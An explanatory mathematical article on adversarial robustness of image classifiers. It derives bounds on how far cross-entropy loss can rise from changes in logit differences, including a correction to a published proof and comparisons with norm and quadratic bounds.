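# Bounding the rise in cross-entropy loss under adversarial perturbation by changes in logit differences

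## What are logits, cross-entropy, hard labels and margins?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can change the label a network picks by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

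The most familiar adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They shifted each input value by 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. They used the gradient of the network's loss to choose whether to shift each value up or down. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it grows as the network gives the correct answer less probability.

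The published confidences give a loss of 0.55 on the original photograph. On the altered one, "panda" had at most 0.7% of the probability, so the loss was at least about 4.96. The general problem is to find how far the loss can rise, given a network, an input and a limit on the perturbation. When the label names a single class, as it usually does, the rise is at most the largest increase in any rival class's score relative to the true class's score, or zero if there is no such increase.

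### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier with K classes ends by computing K real numbers, one per class. The number z_k for class k is its logit. Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponentials are all positive, and dividing them by their sum makes the results add up to 1. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the network predicts that class.

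To judge the probabilities, we compare them with a label. A hard label, or one-hot label, puts all the probability on one class, y. A soft label q spreads the probability over several classes. Some people soften labels because one-hot labels can make a network over-confident. In the version of this "label smoothing" in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the true class gets 1 − α and the other classes share α equally. Another common version shares α equally among all the classes, so with ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 instead of 0.9. Soft labels also arise in knowledge distillation, where one network learns from the outputs of another.

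Cross-entropy is the loss that compares the label with the probabilities. In general it is −Σ_k q_k log p_k, with natural logarithms. For a hard label every term but one vanishes and −log p_y remains, which is 0 when the true class has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability goes to 0. Substituting the softmax formula gives a more useful form:

loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k) = log Σ_k exp(z_k − z_y)

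The true class's term is exp(0) = 1, so the loss is the logarithm of 1 plus the other classes' terms, which are all positive. The loss rises whenever one other class's logit increases relative to the true class's logit and the remaining logit differences stay fixed. Because the loss depends on the network only through its logits, *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) can treat cross-entropy as a convex function of the logit vector and ignore the layers that produce it.

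For example, a model might assign logits (4, 1, 0) to three classes, where the first class is the true one. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 58.32, so softmax gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The loss is −log 0.936 = 0.066. The second form uses only the logit gaps and gives the same loss, log(1 + exp(−3) + exp(−4)) = log 1.068 = 0.066.

Those gaps are the logit differences, d_k = z_k − z_y, and the loss depends on the logits only through them. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels. The logits (104, 101, 100) and (0, −3, −4) therefore have the same loss as (4, 1, 0). Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, call this property translation invariance and note that other common losses share it, including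 the count of errors.

A perturbation that raises every logit by 100 leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. A bound based on how far individual logits move would still be 100 or more. A bound based on changes in logit differences avoids this problem because those differences stay the same.

Shifting each input by 0.007 can move a logit difference by several units. Goodfellow and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from a linear score, a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so if the average weight size is 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but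 the hypothesis is that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. The paper's main evidence is that an attack based on this hypothesis works so well with little computation.

### The margin

The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest rival logit:

m = z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k

The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when another class has a higher logit than the true class. For logits (4, 1, 0), where the first class is the true one, the margin is 4 − 1 = 3. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. Because p_y / p_k = exp(z_y − z_k), a margin of 3 means that the true class is exp(3), or about 20, times as probable as the runner-up.

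The confidences alone therefore bound the panda's margin. On the original photograph, no other class can have had more than the remaining 42.3%, so the margin was at least log(57.7/42.3) = 0.31. On the altered photograph, it was at most about −4.95.

Here, "margin" always means m, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) call the class margin or logit margin in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. They use "input margin" for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Many papers on verification define logit differences as the true class's logit minus the rival's, so their differences are positive for a correct prediction, while d_k is negative.

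### Which perturbations count

Without a limit on the perturbation, the question about the loss has no interesting answer, because an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Researchers therefore fix a set of allowed perturbations, usually all those whose size in some norm is at most ε. The ℓ∞ ball allows each input value to change by at most ε. The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to ε.

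The usual radii are small. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models under the four settings of a public leaderboard. For CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, the settings include an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps) and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the ℓ∞ radius is 4/255.

For CIFAR-10, neither the ℓ∞ ball nor the ℓ2 ball contains the other, so a guarantee for one doesn't automatically hold for the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and changing all of them by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ ball permits, gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, far above the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The ℓ2 ball lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ ball permits. Both balls leave out much of what a real attacker might do. Wong and Kolter mention rotated images and specially made glasses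 that defeat face recognition.

### Worst-case loss, attacks and certificates

The worst-case loss on an input is the highest cross-entropy that any allowed perturbation reaches. Subtracting the loss on the clean input gives the largest possible loss increase. Computing the worst-case loss exactly is generally infeasible. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, treat it as equivalent to finding the smallest logit difference (true class minus rival) under any allowed perturbation, which is NP-hard. Available exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. One can instead bound the worst-case loss from above and below.

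An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes steps that increase the loss and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Its final point is in the ball, so the worst-case loss is at least the loss at that point. It may be higher, because the search can miss the worst point.

An upper bound on the loss needs a proof that covers the whole ball at once. Wong and Kolter enclose all the outputs that the perturbed inputs can produce in a larger, simpler set, and then bound the loss over that set. This bound can be too high, because the larger set contains outputs that no perturbation in the ball produces, but it cannot be too low.

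A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction on a given input. If the prediction is correct, the certificate proves that the margin stays positive throughout the ball. A certificate can also hold for a wrong prediction, which then stays wrong. Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. In practice, most papers use the term for accuracy under a particular attack, often AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on strict robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with both a correct prediction and a certificate, is a lower bound.

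The gap between the limits depends heavily on the network. Wong and Kolter trained a classifier of handwritten digits to make its proofs tight. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, PGD raised its error to 4.11%, and they proved that no attack within that radius could raise it above 5.82%. For an ordinarily trained network, PGD raised the error to 81.68%, and the proven limit was an uninformative 100%.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports an even wider gap on CIFAR-10 with radius 8/255. A network trained on the outputs of attacks kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its certified accuracy on the first 500 test images was 0.0%. A second network, whose training also used proven bounds, had 36.80% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy. The 0.0% does not prove that the first network is fragile. *Cascading Robustness Verification*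 (2026) notes that a fast, approximate verifier can fail to certify an input either because the network is not robust there or because the bound is too loose to show that it is. De Palma used a slower, more exact method, but it had at most 600 seconds per image, so it may have run out of time.

Accuracy measured under one attack can overstate a network's robustness, because another attack may cause more errors. The attacks on RobustBench, the leaderboard that Bunzel draws on, are strong enough to reduce an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.78% on clean images to 0.0%. But one entry's accuracy fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under a different attack, and another's fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a classifier with 48.4% accuracy under a PGD attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

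"Hard label" and "soft label" have a second meaning in work on adversarial attacks, where they describe what the attacker can observe. PGD needs the network's gradients, but other attackers can only submit inputs and see the outputs. If they see only the predicted class, the attack is called a "hard-label attack", as in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025). If they see the probabilities, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls those outputs soft labels. These terms are unrelated to the labels in the cross-entropy formula, so a hard-label attacker can attack a network trained on soft labels, and vice versa.

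### Two ways to measure robustness

One can measure robustness by how much the loss rises or by whether the margin stays positive. These measures can rank two perturbations differently, because a perturbation that makes the margin negative may raise the loss less than one that keeps the margin positive.

Suppose a perturbation moves the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 0). The loss rises by 0.342, from 0.066 to 0.408, but the margin is still positive, at 1, and the prediction does not change. Now suppose the network is barely right on another input, and a perturbation moves its logits from (1.1, 1, −3) to (1, 1.1, −3). The loss rises by only 0.100, from 0.653 to 0.753, but the prediction is now wrong. The size of a loss increase is therefore not enough to tell whether the predicted label changed, and one also needs the starting loss. With many classes, even the loss itself can mislead. *Algorithms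 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which a correct prediction has a higher loss than a wrong one.

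## Why can the loss rise by no more than the largest change in a logit difference?

With a hard label, a perturbation can change the loss only by changing the logit differences d_k = z_k − z_y. The logit-difference change a_k is the value of d_k on the perturbed input minus its value on the clean input. A positive a_k means the perturbation raised class k's logit relative to the true class's. For the true class y, d_y is always 0, so a_y is also 0. A published proof of the bound omits this zero and contains a false step as a result.

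### The loss increase as a weighted average

The clean loss is log Σ_k exp(d_k). On the perturbed input each d_k becomes d_k + a_k, so the loss becomes log Σ_k exp(d_k + a_k). Subtracting one logarithm from the other gives the logarithm of a ratio:

loss increase = log [ Σ_k exp(d_k) exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(d_j) ]

Each factor exp(a_k) has the coefficient exp(d_k) / Σ_j exp(d_j), which is softmax applied to the logit differences. Subtracting z_y from every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so this coefficient is p_k, the probability of class k on the clean input. Therefore

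loss increase = log Σ_k p_k exp(a_k)

This formula is exact for any two lists of finite logits with the same label. It doesn't require a small perturbation or a smooth network, and it involves no norm.

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the numbers exp(a_k). A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member or fall below its smallest. Taking logarithms preserves the order, so

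min_k a_k ≤ loss increase ≤ max_k a_k

The right-hand inequality is the maximum bound. The minimum and maximum run over all classes, including the true one. Because a_y = 0, the upper limit is never negative and the lower limit is never positive. The loss can therefore rise only if some other class's logit increases relative to the true class's, and fall only if one decreases relative to it.

For example, suppose the first class is the true one and a perturbation moves the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (2.5, 2, 0.2). The true class's logit falls by 1.5 and class 2's rises by 1, so a_2 = 2.5. Class 3's logit rises by 0.2, so a_3 = 1.7.

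| Class | Clean logit | Perturbed logit | a_k | Clean p_k | p_k exp(a_k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.047 | 0.568 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.017 | 0.094 |

The last column adds up to 1.598, so the loss rises by log 1.598 = 0.469. Computing the two losses separately gives the same rise, from 0.066 to 0.535. The maximum bound is 2.5, more than five times the actual rise. Class 2's gain multiplies its term by exp(2.5), or about 12, but class 2 started with less than 5% of the probability, so the average grows much less.

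One can also use the bound in reverse. If the loss rose by r, at least one rival class's logit must have gained at least r on the true class's logit. In the panda example, the loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96, so some class's logit gained at least 4.41 on the logit for "panda". The published confidences are consistent with this. "Gibbon" had at most 42.3% of the probability on the original photograph and 99.3% on the altered one, so its logit gained at least 5.27 on the logit for "panda".

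### When the bound is nearly attained

The rise in loss equals the bound, the largest a_k, only if all the a_k are equal. Softmax gives every class a positive probability, so any class with a smaller a_k makes the average lower than the maximum. But a_y is 0, so if all the a_k are equal, they are all 0 and the loss doesn't change. For every other perturbation, the change in loss is strictly less than the bound.

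The bound can be close to the actual loss increase. Every term in the sum is positive, so the sum is at least p_k exp(a_k) for any class k, and its logarithm, the loss increase, is at least a_k + log p_k. If k is the class with the largest change, the bound exceeds the loss increase by at most −log p_k, which is about 0.01 when that class has 99% of the probability on the clean input.

The loss can rise by almost the full bound when the network is already confidently wrong. Suppose there are two classes, the first is the true one, and the logits move from (0, 5) to (0, 7). The wrong class starts with 99.3% of the probability, and the logit difference changes by 2. The loss rises by 1.994, just under the bound of 2.

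For a correct prediction, the bound can be close to the actual rise only in relative terms. If class 2 in the three-class example gained 50 instead of 2.5, the loss would rise by about 46.9. The bound would be too high by −log 0.0466 ≈ 3.07, which is only about 6% of the bound. Perturbations of ordinary size don't produce such gains on a network with moderate logits, and for a confident, correct prediction the bound is usually far from the actual rise. Bounds that also use the clean probabilities can be much tighter.

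We can also see why the starting probabilities matter by moving the logits in a straight line from their clean values to their perturbed ones. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) analyses paths of this kind in its study of how large a training step can safely be. The relevant function is log-sum-exp, log Σ_k exp(z_k). Its gradient is softmax, a standard fact that *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) also uses. At each point on the line, the slope of log-sum-exp is therefore the average of the logit changes, weighted by the softmax probabilities at that point.

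The hard-label loss is the log-sum-exp of the logit differences, so its slope along the path is a weighted average of the a_k. The slope therefore always lies between the smallest and largest a_k. The total rise equals the average slope over the path, so it lies between the same two values, which gives a second proof of both inequalities.

In the three-class example, the slope is 0.146 at the start, when class 2 has 4.7% of the probability, and 0.988 at the end, when class 2 has 35.5%. The slope never decreases, because its rate of change is the variance of the a_k under the current probabilities. It would get close to 2.5 only if class 2 had nearly all the probability.

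### What the hard label does

We measure every change relative to the class given by the hard label. The table below uses the same two sets of logits, (4, 1, 0) and (2.5, 2, 0.2), but varies the true class.

| True class | a_1, a_2, a_3 | Lower limit | Loss change | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2.5, 1.7 | 0 | 0.469 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −2.5, 0, −0.8 | −2.5 | −2.031 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.7, 0.8, 0 | −1.7 | −1.231 | 0.8 |

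The two limits are 2.5 apart in every row. This distance is the largest logit change minus the smallest, here 1 − (−1.5), so it doesn't depend on the label. Changing the label shifts both limits by the same amount. A perturbation that raises the loss under one label can therefore lower it under another, and a bound on the loss increase must depend on the label to distinguish the two cases.

The first step of the derivation uses the hard label to reduce the loss to −log p_y, so only one logit, z_y, is subtracted from the others. With a soft label, no single class can serve as the reference, so the bound needs a different form.

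### Bounds that use only the size of the logit changes

A simpler bound uses only the largest absolute change in any logit and does not depend on the label. *DV-Lens* (2026), a study of the parameters of language models, proves that the loss changes by at most twice this amount. The maximum bound and its lower counterpart imply this, because each a_k is the change in one logit minus the change in another, so its absolute value is at most twice the largest absolute change.

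In the three-class example, the logits change by −1.5, 1 and 0.2, so the simpler bound is 3 and the maximum bound is 2.5. The two bounds agree when the true class's logit falls by some amount, a rival's rises by the same amount, and no other logit moves further. But if every logit rises by 100, the simpler bound is 200 and the maximum bound is 0. The simpler bound has the advantage that it needs only one number and holds for every label.

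The same lemma in *DV-Lens* splits the loss change into two parts. The first is the average of the a_k weighted by the clean probabilities, which is the slope at the start of the path. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean probabilities to the perturbed ones, which measures how much the two distributions differ. In the three-class example, the loss change is 0.146 + 0.323 = 0.469. Because the divergence is never negative, the loss rises by at least the weighted average of the a_k.

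One can also bound the change in loss using only the sizes of the changes in the logit differences. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) uses the fact that log-sum-exp changes by at most the largest absolute change in any of its inputs. With the logit differences as inputs, the loss can therefore rise or fall by at most the largest absolute value of a_k. The maximum bound is tighter than this size-only bound whenever the a_k with the largest absolute value is negative. If one rival's logit difference falls by 5 and another's rises by 1, the size-only bound permits the loss to rise by 5, but the maximum bound permits a rise of only 1.

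Some bounds also use the shape of the loss. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, for example, bounds the loss on the perturbed input by a quadratic function of the perturbed logits.

### The published proof and its gap

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derived a version of the maximum bound for changes to a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, while the input stays fixed. Weights can change when an attacker flips bits in the memory that stores them, or when someone rounds them to save memory.

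The goal was a training loss that is an upper limit on the worst-case loss over all allowed weight changes. Finding the worst case exactly is hard because it means maximising a non-concave function. The paper first treats ramp loss, which depends on the logits only through the margin, so a limit on the logit differences converts directly into a limit on the loss. Cross-entropy depends on all the logit differences at once and needs its own argument, which the paper gives in Appendix B.2.

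The argument assumes a hard label, so the loss increase is log(p_y / p′_y), where a prime marks a value after the perturbation. Substituting the softmax formula gives

loss increase = log [ exp(z_y − z′_y) · Σ_k exp(z′_k) / Σ_k exp(z_k) ]

The derivation is exact up to this point, and the expression equals log Σ_k p_k exp(a_k). The next step replaces the ratio of the two sums with the largest ratio of matching terms, exp(z′_k) / exp(z_k). This is a valid upper limit because the ratio of the sums is an average of the terms' ratios, weighted by the clean probabilities. Tsai and colleagues describe the step as "taking the maximum in the set of all ratios", but their formula takes the maximum over the rival classes only and leaves out the true class's ratio, which can be the largest.

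The problem appears even with two classes. Suppose the first class is the true one and the logits move from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The rival's logit falls by 1 relative to the true class's, so a_2 = −1, and the formula implies that the loss must fall by at least 1. That is impossible, because the loss starts at log 2 = 0.693 and cannot become negative. It actually falls to 0.313, a change of −0.380. The true class's ratio is exp(1) = 2.718 and the rival's is 1, so the rival's ratio is too small to be an upper limit on the ratio of the sums, which is 1.859.

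Including the true class repairs the step. It adds a_y = 0 to the values under the maximum, so the limit in this example becomes 0, and −0.380 is below it. In general, the correct statement is

loss increase ≤ max(0, max over k ≠ y of a_k)

The omission makes no difference if at least one rival's logit rises or stays level relative to the label's, because the maximum over the rivals is then already at least 0. It matters only if every rival's logit falls relative to the label's, in which case the loss falls too. The published inequality then always fails with two classes, but can happen to hold with more. In the second row of the label table, the two rivals fall by 2.5 and 0.8, so the published inequality would require the loss change to be at most −0.8. The actual change is −2.031, which satisfies the inequality because the rival that fell by 2.5 had held 93.6% of the probability.

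The gap therefore affects only perturbations that help the network, and it disappears in the worst case over any set of perturbations that includes making no change. With no change, every a_k is 0, so the largest rival change over the set is at least 0, and including another zero in the maximum does not raise it.

### Why the final training loss survives

As a last step, Tsai and colleagues replace each a_k with an error term, η, which they calculate from the sizes of the allowed weight changes and the norms of the network's weights and layer outputs. Their surrogate training loss is the clean cross-entropy plus the largest η over the rival classes.

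Each η is a sum of products of nonnegative sizes and norms, so it is never negative. If each η is also a valid upper limit on its a_k, the largest η is at least as large as every rival's change and at least 0. It is therefore at least as large as the corrected maximum, which makes the surrogate an upper limit on the perturbed loss. In the two-class counterexample, the surrogate is at least 0.693, above the actual perturbed loss of 0.313. Whether each η is a valid limit depends on how changes pass through the layers of the network, not on cross-entropy.

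The last step of the proof also has an equals sign where it should have "at most", because the theorem behind η gives only an upper limit on each change. The paper defines a pairwise margin as a logit minus itself, which would make every margin 0, but the rest of the proof uses the intended definition, one class's logit minus another's. Neither error affects the surrogate.

The conference version, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021), has the same gap. Its appendix also takes the maximum over the rivals only, gives the same reason for the step and arrives at the same surrogate loss.

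### From perturbed weights to perturbed inputs

The proof also applies to adversarial examples because it only compares two lists of logits under the same label. Once the network has produced the logits, the proof doesn't use the weights, and it holds whatever made the logits differ.

A small linear classifier can produce the three-class example in both ways. Suppose it has two input values, x_1 and x_2, and computes

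z_1 = 4x_1 − 1.5x_2

z_2 = x_1 + x_2

z_3 = 0.2x_2

The input (1, 0) gives the logits (4, 1, 0), and changing it to (1, 1) gives (2.5, 2, 0.2). Keeping the input at (1, 0) and changing the three weights on x_1 from 4, 1 and 0 to 2.5, 2 and 0.2 gives the same perturbed logits. The values of a_k, the loss increase of 0.469 and the bound of 2.5 are the same in both cases.

The cause of the perturbation does matter if we want to bound a_k without computing the perturbed logits. Limiting how far the weights can move gives a different bound on the logit differences than limiting how far the input can move, so we cannot simply reuse the η for weight perturbations for inputs.

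In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, the same four researchers (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) let an attacker change the input and the weights at the same time, and proved an upper limit on the resulting change in any logit difference. Their limit is the sum of two nonnegative terms. The second term contains only effects of perturbing the weights, so it is zero if the weights stay fixed. The first term then gives a limit for perturbed inputs alone.

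They added the largest value of each term to the classification loss, with adjustable coefficients, but gave no separate proof that the result is an upper bound on the perturbed cross-entropy. The maximum bound proves this when both coefficients are at least 1. The two largest values then add up to at least 0 and at least as much as every a_k, so their sum is no smaller than the loss increase. In the experiments, however, the coefficients were 0.25 or less. At these values, the added terms still penalise sensitivity to perturbations, but the maximum bound no longer guarantees that the training loss is an upper bound on the perturbed loss.

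## How loose is the bound, and which bounds are tighter?

In the three-class example, where the logits move from (4, 1, 0) to (2.5, 2, 0.2), the maximum bound is 2.5 but the loss rises by only 0.469. The bound is loose because it ignores how little probability the incorrect classes start with. It treats class 2 as if it started with all the probability, when it had only 4.7%.

Anyone who knows every a_k and every clean probability can compute the exact rise and doesn't need a bound. A bound is useful to someone who knows only the largest a_k, for example, or only the overall size of the logit change. Also knowing p_y can make the bound much tighter.

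### Counting the true class separately

The simplest improvement uses the fact that a_y is exactly 0. Let A be the largest a_k among the rivals. In the exact formula, log Σ_k p_k exp(a_k), we can replace each rival's exp(a_k) with exp(A) and leave the true class's factor at 1. This gives the refined bound:

loss increase ≤ log(p_y + (1 − p_y) exp(A))

In the example, the refined bound is log(0.936 + 0.064 × 12.18) = 0.538, only 0.07 above the true rise. The remaining error comes from class 3, whose logit gained 1.7 on the true class's logit, while the bound uses 2.5 for every rival class. The bound is exact when all rivals gain the same amount, so it is always exact with two classes. It also holds when a perturbation lowers the loss. For the move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where the published proof fails, it gives the correct change of −0.380.

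The expression inside the logarithm is a weighted average of 1 and exp(A), so the refined bound never exceeds the maximum bound. The two are equal only when A = 0. The table shows how the refined bound depends on the true class's starting probability when A = 2.5. The maximum bound is 2.5 regardless of that probability.

| Clean p_y | Refined bound for A = 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.491 |
| 0.1 | 2.404 |
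| 0.5 | 1.886 |
| 0.9 | 0.751 |
| 0.99 | 0.106 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 |

As p_y approaches 0, the refined bound approaches A, so it hardly improves on A when the network is confidently wrong. As p_y approaches 1 with A fixed, the bound approaches (1 − p_y)(exp(A) − 1), which shrinks to 0. But exp(A) grows quickly, so for any p_y below 1, the bound is still large if A is large enough. When A is positive, the refined bound is smaller than A by at most −log(1 − p_y), which is about 4.6 at p_y = 0.99, however large A is.

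The refined bound is equivalent to saying that a perturbation can multiply the odds against the true class by at most exp(A). In the example, the odds start at 14.7 to 1 in favour of the true class. The perturbation can divide these odds by at most exp(2.5), which leaves at least 1.2 to 1, or a probability of at least 54.7% for the true class. The actual probability after the perturbation is 58.6%.

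Working backwards from the loss also gives a stronger conclusion than before. In the panda example, the odds for "panda" fell from 57.7 : 42.3 to at most 0.7 : 99.3, so some other class's logit must have risen by at least 5.27 relative to the logit for "panda". The maximum bound gives only 4.41. This calculation doesn't need the confidence for "gibbon".

### A first-order term and a divergence

If we know the whole change in the logit vector, we can split the loss increase into a part that is easy to compute and a part that needs a bound. Let δ be the perturbed logits minus the clean ones, so a_k = δ_k − δ_y. Let e_y be the vector with 1 in the true class's position and 0 elsewhere, and let ⟨u, v⟩ be the dot product of u and v.

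Lemma E.2 of *DV-Lens* starts from the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖p′) = Σ_k p_k (log p_k − log p′_k). Each log p_k is z_k minus the log-sum-exp of the logits, which we can write as LSE(z). Substituting this for both sets of probabilities gives

KL(p‖p′) = LSE(z′) − LSE(z) − ⟨p, δ⟩

The loss is LSE(z) − z_y, so it rises by LSE(z′) − LSE(z) − δ_y. Combining the two equations gives

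loss increase = ⟨p − e_y, δ⟩ + KL(p‖p′)

The vector p − e_y is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, so the first term is the rise we would predict if the loss kept its initial slope. The divergence is the error in that prediction. In the example, the gradient is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017) and δ is (−1.5, 1, 0.2), so the first term is 0.146 and the divergence is 0.323, as before.

The same lemma limits the divergence. Adding KL(p′‖p), which is never negative, to the divergence gives ⟨p − p′, z − z′⟩, which is at most 2‖δ‖∞, twice the largest absolute logit change. In the example this limit is 3, about nine times the divergence. The limit is much looser for small changes, because the divergence is then roughly proportional to the square of the change. If we shrink δ to a tenth of its size, the limit falls to 0.3 but the divergence falls to 0.0017.

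### Bounds from the norm of the logit change

Some bounds on the loss use only the norm of δ. To derive them, we return to the straight path from the clean logits to the perturbed ones. The slope of the loss at each point on this path is ⟨p − e_y, δ⟩, where p now means the softmax probabilities at that point. The true class's entry in p − e_y is −(1 − p_y), and the other classes' entries are positive and sum to 1 − p_y. The absolute values of the entries therefore sum to 2(1 − p_y), which is less than 2, and the Euclidean length is at most √2(1 − p_y), which is less than √2.

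Hölder's inequality limits ⟨u, v⟩ to the product of suitable norms of u and v. Applying it at every point gives the earlier bound of twice the largest absolute logit change, and a second bound that uses the Euclidean norm:

loss increase ≤ 2‖δ‖∞

loss increase ≤ √2‖δ‖₂

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) proves that, for hard labels, the loss changes by at most 2^(1−1/p) times the ℓp norm of δ, for any p ≥ 1. Setting p to 2 or infinity gives the two bounds above, and setting p to 1 bounds the change in loss by the sum of the absolute logit changes.

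The multiplier √2 applies to the worst starting point, where one wrong class already has nearly all the probability. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* (2026) gives the same limit on the gradient's length, and also gives the length when all K logits are equal, which is √(1 − 1/K), or 0.949 for ten classes.

The maximum bound is never weaker than any of these norm bounds. We have already seen this for 2‖δ‖∞. For the Euclidean norm, it is obvious if the maximum bound is 0. Otherwise the maximum bound equals δ_k − δ_y for some rival k, and δ_k − δ_y ≤ |δ_k| + |δ_y| ≤ √2 · √(δ_k² + δ_y²) ≤ √2‖δ‖₂, where the last step adds the other classes' squares. The same argument works for every other ℓp norm.

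In the example, the ℓ∞ bound is 3 and the Euclidean bound is √2 × 1.814 = 2.565. The Euclidean bound is close to the maximum bound because the true class and one rival account for nearly all the movement. Neither norm bound is always tighter than the other. If all ten logits of a classifier move by 1 in either direction, the ℓ∞ bound is 2 and the Euclidean bound is 4.47.

Norm bounds also count equal shifts of all the logits, which cannot affect the loss. We can tighten these bounds by subtracting a constant from every entry of δ before taking the norm. Subtracting the average lowers the Euclidean bound in the example from 2.565 to 2.553. For the ℓ∞ bound, the best constant is halfway between the largest and smallest changes, which turns the bound into max δ − min δ. In the example, this equals 2.5, the same as the maximum bound, because the true class's logit fell furthest.

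### The quadratic bound

Norm bounds assume that the slope could be at its steepest along the whole path. A quadratic bound starts with the actual slope and limits how quickly it can increase. By Taylor's theorem, the loss increase is exactly

⟨p − e_y, δ⟩ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, at some point between the clean and perturbed logits. We don't know which point, so we need a limit on H that holds everywhere. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* proves that the norm of H is at most ½, which gives

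loss increase ≤ ⟨p − e_y, δ⟩ + ¼‖δ‖₂²

The Hessian H is the derivative of the gradient p − e_y. Since e_y is constant, H is the Jacobian of softmax, with diagonal entries p_j(1 − p_j) and off-diagonal entries −p_i p_j. The absolute values in column j sum to 2p_j(1 − p_j), which is at most ½, with equality at p_j = ½. H is symmetric, so the same limit holds for its rows. The square of a matrix's spectral norm is at most its largest absolute column sum times its largest absolute row sum, so the spectral norm of H is at most ½.

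Luo and colleagues reach the same limit using variances. For any vector v, the quantity vᵀHv is the variance of v's entries when we draw each entry with its class's probability. If the entries lie between s and t, the variance is at most (t − s)²/4. For a vector of length 1, (t − s)² is at most 2, so the variance is at most ½. The curvature is therefore greatest when two classes split nearly all the probability equally and their logits move in opposite directions.

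*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the Hessian limit of ½ holds in every ℓp norm with p at least 1, for any number of classes, and that no smaller number works. Many earlier papers used 1, which is valid but would double the quadratic term. Nair also mentions a paper that reported ¼, which is too small. For example, if two classes each have probability ½ and their logits change by −0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.120. A limit of ½ allows 0.125, but a limit of ¼ would allow only 0.0625, less than the actual divergence.

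In the three-class example, the squared logit changes sum to 3.29, so the quadratic bound is 0.146 + 0.8225 = 0.968, about twice the true rise. An older limit on the Hessian, due to Böhning, also accounts for the fact that shifting all logits equally doesn't change the loss. *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017) gives it as ½(I − 11ᵀ/K), where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. Using this limit is the same as first subtracting the average change from δ, and it lowers the bound slightly, to 0.961.

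### Replacing the Euclidean norm with Hoeffding's lemma

The quadratic term ¼‖δ‖₂² adds up the squared changes of all the classes, but the variance depends on how far apart the changes are. Hoeffding's lemma uses this directly. As *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023) states it, a random variable X with mean μ and values between s and t satisfies

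E[exp(X)] ≤ exp(μ + (t − s)²/8)

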